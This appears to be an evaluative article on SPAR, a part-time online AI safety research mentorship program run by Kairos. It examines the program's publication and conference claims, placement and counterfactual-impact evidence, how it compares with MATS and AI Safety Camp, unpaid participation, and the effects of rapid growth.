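| Work | Round | Where it appeared | Link to SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine and colleagues, misinformation | Spring 2023 | Conference workshop | On the organizers' list |
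| Lermen and colleagues, shutdown | Spring 2023 | Public write-up, no venue given | On the organizers' list |
| Jenner and colleagues, comparison of methods | Spring 2023 | Public write-up, no venue given | On the organizers' list |
| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | Before the MATS work | Main conference | Began in SPAR, produced in MATS |
| Agrawal and colleagues, collusion | Spring 2025 | Conference workshop | All work done in SPAR |
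| Epstein, sovereign wealth funds | Spring 2025 | Research organization's website | Part of a SPAR fellowship |
| Xu and colleagues, human and AI judgment | Fall 2025 | Preprint | Would not exist without SPAR |

Only one of the seven is a main-conference paper, and SPAR shares the credit for it with MATS. Workshops usually have lighter review than the conferences that host them, and they often accept unfinished work. This suits a three-month project well, but it makes a workshop paper weaker evidence of quality than a main-conference paper.

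SPAR's claim may be true, but there seems to be no complete public list of papers to check it against. SPAR publishes long lists of projects, but its site shows only a selection of research. The 11 projects listed for Spring 2023 have three known write-ups (27 percent), though the organizers called their list incomplete and more may have followed. For Spring 2025, "most" would mean at least 22 of the 43 projects. The Demo Day page names every mentor and mentee, so anyone could test this by searching for papers by members of each team.

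SPAR's claims about prestigious venues need similar care. In May 2025 it announced that projects from that spring had "been accepted to leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML". This is very unlikely to be true of NeurIPS, which had not yet chosen its 2025 papers and had held its 2024 conference before the round began. ICML's deadline for main-conference papers had also passed before the round officially started, but a workshop paper or a project that started early could explain the ICML claim. By December, SPAR was crediting earlier rounds instead.

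SPAR told applicants for Spring 2026 that past participants had published at NeurIPS and ICML, which would be true even if they did the work somewhere else. Its site makes the stronger claim that the conferences accepted SPAR research. The site and the December 2025 Demo Day announcement both say that TIME magazine has covered SPAR research, but neither names the project alongside the claim.

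## Judging whether the program works

### What would count as success

Producing papers is only one of SPAR's aims. SPAR tells mentees that they will build research skills and "learn whether this path is right" for them, and tells mentors that they will get help with their projects. In its advertisement for a head of SPAR, Kairos described the larger purpose as training researchers whose work has a real effect on how AI development turns out.

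Each aim needs different evidence. For mentees, mentors could rate research skills at the start and end of a round. A mentee who learns in three months that research is a bad fit has also benefited from SPAR, though that person would count as a failure if success were measured by jobs. For mentors, the test is whether they finish work they could not have done alone, and whether they come back. For the field, the test is still whether SPAR meets the aim the Berkeley organizers set in 2023, which was to have people doing useful work who would not have entered the field without SPAR. This counterfactual effect is by far the hardest to measure.

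### About 80 people in full-time jobs

Kairos published its main evidence when it announced the $50 million grant. It identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs, in what it called a "shallow retrospective". An AI agent searched all the historical program data for people who now work in AI safety. Staff then checked each match by hand and kept only jobs at organizations they considered "mission-aligned", which Kairos calls a relatively high bar.

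In June 2026 Kairos said it had trained more than 1,000 people. The 8 percent you get by dividing 80 by 1,000 is not SPAR's placement rate, because both numbers include Kairos's other programs, such as the one for organizers of university groups, and Kairos has not published SPAR's share of either. The two numbers may also cover different people. Kairos trained the 1,000 in just under two years, while "all historical program data" may go back to rounds of SPAR before the handover.

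Many of the 1,000 have also had little time to find a job. Kairos put the total at just over 600 in October 2025, so about 400 people joined in the next eight months. Some were students who could not start full-time work before they graduated.

Kairos calls its count conservative, and it probably is. The manual check removed false matches but could not add people the agent had missed. The count probably also excludes former mentees who are now doing a PhD on AI safety or research on a personal grant. SPAR's own rate could be well above or below 8 percent.

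### How much credit belongs to SPAR

Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 moved mainly because of its programs. It gives three reasons: its programs reach people early, many of the 80 had not taken part in any other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after.

The first reason is weaker for SPAR than for university groups. In an April 2026 post, Kairos described the usual research path as an introductory course from BlueDot, then ARENA, SPAR, MATS and a junior research job. Someone who reaches SPAR on this path has already decided to take AI safety seriously. As for the second reason, a person who used only one program might have used another if it had not existed. The surveys could be better evidence, but Kairos did not publish the results with the announcement.

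In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs, audited 17 of them, including SPAR and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. In one MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. SPAR's mentees are all willing to work unpaid, but giving up five hours a week at home shows much less determination than moving to another city for a full-time program.

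Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. In the full version, called a regression discontinuity design, the researcher ranks applicants by score and checks whether the share working in AI safety 18 months later jumps at the cutoff. Applicants just above and below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump would be the effect of the program. Most outcomes are public on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so nobody would need to answer a survey.

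SPAR has no single admissions cutoff, because each mentor chooses separately, but it could compare mentees with the runners-up for the same projects, though some runners-up will have joined another SPAR team. Suppose 10 percent of runners-up and 20 percent of mentees reached a safety job within 18 months. A study with about 200 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the figures were 10 and 15 percent, the study would need nearly 700 people in each group for the same chance. SPAR took more than 700 mentees in the two rounds from Fall 2025 to Spring 2026, while MATS would need about six rounds to reach that number.

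Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that this method misses the participants who have the most impact. They estimated roughly that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and said those three are never near the cutoff. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism similarly suggested that one person in a group of 60 might account for about half of its impact. Thomas-Walters replied to that commenter that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. None of the three offered data to settle this. If the question is whether SPAR should keep adding places, though, the people near the cutoff are the right ones to study.

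Even a good comparison of applicants would not show whom employers would otherwise have hired. If a former mentee takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field has not gained a researcher. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done without the person they hired. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied in a comment on the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, so a job that starts six months earlier is a gain even if the person would have got there eventually. SPAR could also speed up entry into the field, and comparing its mentees with runners-up could measure that effect.

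Coefficient Giving, the funder, has more evidence on programs of this kind, but little of what it has published is about SPAR. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty percent named a program or organization funded by Bergal's team among the four biggest influences on their careers. The team found some respondents through those same organizations, and respondents knew who was running the survey. Bergal writes that there are "massive amounts of evidence" for all three kinds of work Kairos does, but this survey cannot be evidence for SPAR because it mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, before SPAR existed. Kidd says the funder has studied MATS closely without publishing the results and expects it did the same for other large grantees, so a better assessment of SPAR may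 exist in private.

### How soon mentees have an impact

When Kairos began, it estimated that the most talented people in its programs would take one to three years to have an impact. It worried that this was too slow if very powerful AI arrived soon. It now estimates around five to nine months, and the shorter estimate is one reason it is spending more on people early in their careers.

The estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising. For SPAR, Kairos says this "might be" the top tenth, or about 40 of the 400 mentees in Spring 2026. Kairos does not define impact or say what starting point it measures time from.

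Data from recent rounds can make people seem to move into safety jobs faster than they do. Spring 2026 projects began in mid-February, so any mentee from that round who had a safety job by September found it within about seven months of starting. Those who will take two years are not in the data yet. Kairos could avoid this error by comparing how many people from each round moved within, say, nine months. Kairos writes that many are moving "unusually fast" compared with when it started, but it gives no figures.

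The best people could still plausibly move into AI safety work quickly. Bergal has often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. MATS reports that 61 percent of the scholars in an extension of its Spring 2024 program were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Those scholars had already finished a full-time program and won a place in the extension, so their results are a better guide to SPAR's top tenth than to its average mentee.

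Kairos thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency. More people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. Those who are hired benefit quickly, but a mentee outside the top tenth who copies them takes the same risk with a lower chance of being hired.

### Three careers

There is little public information about what SPAR mentees did after the program. SPAR's website quotes Greta, a mentee who worked on detecting undesired behavior in AI systems. Greta received an offer for an AI safety job at Google during the round, started the job just as the round ended, and wrote that the experience "no doubt helped". It may well have, but anyone who gets such an offer within three months of joining SPAR was probably a strong candidate at the start.

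Andy Arditi, first author of the refusal paper, and Simon Lermen, who co-wrote a paper from the first round, were both SPAR mentors by Spring 2025. If many people return like this, SPAR is helping to train its own future mentors, which would matter a good deal because its growth depends on finding mentors.

These cases are visible because they went well. The website has four testimonials, all warm, but SPAR could find four happy people among hundreds of mentees even if most were disappointed. Accounts that SPAR did not choose are rare. The one by yeedrag describes getting in but not the project that followed. Xu and colleagues credit SPAR with making their study possible, but SPAR also helped pay for it. A prospective mentee would learn more by writing to two or three people from a mentor's last team, whose names are often on the Demo Day page.

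### SPAR, MATS and AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018, is the program most like SPAR. Both are part-time and online, and neither pays its participants.

| | SPAR | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5–20 hours a week for three months | Part-time | Full-time for ten weeks |
| Pay | None in 2025 | None | $1,250 a week |
| Location | Online | Online | Berkeley and London |
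| Selectivity | At least 8% accepted (Fall 2026 forecast) | Less competitive than paid fellowships | About 5.5% received offers (Summer 2026) |

The MATS rate is based on about 2,200 applications and about 120 offers for its summer round (MATS, 2026). By this measure, SPAR is now almost as hard to get into overall, but some of its projects are easier to get into than others. The day before applications closed for Fall 2026, Covarrubias wrote that around 67 projects still had fewer than 20 applications each.

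A MATS participant works about 400 hours over ten full-time weeks, while a SPAR mentee works between 65 and 260. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, predicts lower figures for short or remote programs. It also notes that a program whose participants are less committed to AI safety has more room to change what they do, so a lower placement rate would not prove that SPAR has a smaller effect per person.

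In a MATS survey, alumni most often credited the program with improving their research skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The sample was small and leaned toward successful alumni. SPAR can provide all four benefits, but less of each. A mentor who meets a mentee one-on-one for half an hour every two weeks spends only about three hours alone with them in a round, which is not much to base a reference on.

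A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* suggests taking an introductory course and applying to the paid fellowships first. Those who don't get in can do SPAR or AI Safety Camp and then apply again. This order makes sense for anyone free to work full-time, but SPAR may be the better first choice for someone who has to keep a job.

AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including its least flattering estimate. Kidd pointed out that the camp had more reason to pay for one because it had trouble raising money. That explains why richer programs have not done the same, but a program with Kairos's budget could easily afford an outside assessment.

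### Who can afford to take part

Unpaid work favors people with savings, a good salary or supportive parents. A student who works part-time to pay the rent may not have five spare hours a week, and mentees who can give 20 hours will probably get more out of the project.

Full-time programs exclude other people, such as those who cannot leave their families or put a career on hold for months. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* describes a 14-week part-time course for them. SPAR suits them too, and its Fall 2025 mentees lived in 55 countries. An engineer in Nairobi who has children can join SPAR more easily than MATS, though a student in Berkeley with no money would find MATS easier.

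The stipends that Kairos was considering in June 2026 could help. Paying 500 mentees $20 an hour for 12 hours a week would cost about $1.6 million a round. Two rounds would take about an eighth of the average of $25 million a year that Kairos gets from its new grant. Kairos could afford that, but pay would also attract more applicants, and the program has just received 6,000 applications. Paying only those who say they could not otherwise take part would cost less.

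### Could the training speed up AI?

Someone who learns to study how models work can use the same skills to make models more capable, and AI companies pay well for that work. A commenter on the funding announcement asked how Kairos would make sure the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster.

Someone who runs a university AI safety group and knows Kairos's programs, but does not work there, replied that Kairos screens applicants for whether they care about making AI go well. They added that losing one trainee to capabilities work is probably worth it for each one gained in safety, because safety has far fewer people. The first commenter was not satisfied, and asked them to imagine a world with nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and whether a program that trains equal numbers of both would speed up AI progress there or slow it down.

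Suppose there are 9,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group. Safety grows by 50 percent and capabilities by about 6 percent, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a clear improvement if what matters is how much safety work accompanies each advance, but it makes things slightly worse if the main danger is the speed of progress. The first commenter thought a good answer would be a robust program to encourage people to leave jobs where they think they are doing harm.

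Given the subjects of SPAR's projects, about a third of which were on policy and governance in Spring 2026, probably many more of its alumni work on safety than on capabilities. But the announcement gives only the number in safety jobs. The agent that searched for them could also count alumni who now work on capabilities, and publishing both numbers would address much of this worry.

### Supervision during fast growth

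SPAR has grown by adding mentors, and the new ones may be less experienced or have less time than the earlier ones. The whole field is short of people who can supervise. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers to mentor junior ones was holding organizations back.

SPAR partly avoids this shortage by using late-stage PhD students and MATS alumni as mentors, whom most organizations would not yet ask to lead a team. They get practice in supervising, which the field needs. Their beginner's mistakes can harm their mentees, however, and the planned research managers are supposed to reduce that harm.

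Another reply to worries about growth, from *AI safety undervalues founders*, is that later programs such as MATS can keep high standards and filter out any weaker people whom wide recruitment brings in. This protects the field but doesn't help a mentee who has spent 200 hours on a badly supervised project. That mentee would have been better off in a smaller SPAR with better mentors, if it had accepted them.

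### Does the field need more researchers?

Kairos itself argued in an April post, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, that the field is now shorter of people who can run programs, manage projects and found organizations than of researchers. That is awkward for SPAR, which trains researchers. About 20 research fellowships, including SPAR, were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programs for other kinds of work would train about 300. Research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs may get hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements.

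Kairos adds that each extra researcher now brings a smaller return, "especially outside the top 10%", and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. SPAR expected to take more than 900 mentees across its two rounds in 2026, which would be over a third of the research fellows in the estimate. By Kairos's reasoning, the field needs researchers like the typical SPAR mentee less than it used to.

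Kairos bases its argument on two years of running programs, hiring experience and talks with about 30 senior leaders, not on published hiring data. It also used the post to launch a program for generalists. Żurek reaches a similar view of the shortage in a review, but the review draws on some of the same anecdotes, and Kairos's co-director, Neav Topaz, gave feedback on it. Kairos claims only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more.

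For Fall 2026, SPAR offered 18 projects that were for generalists or involved work other than research. At three mentees each, they would take about 54 people, or roughly a tenth of the round. That is a small change, and Kairos observes that research fellowships are much better at drawing undecided people into research than at preparing researchers for anything else. SPAR could do more by recruiting more mid-career professionals. Żurek thinks new research programs are still worthwhile if they reach more senior people. A part-time program is one of the few that such people can try without quitting their jobs.
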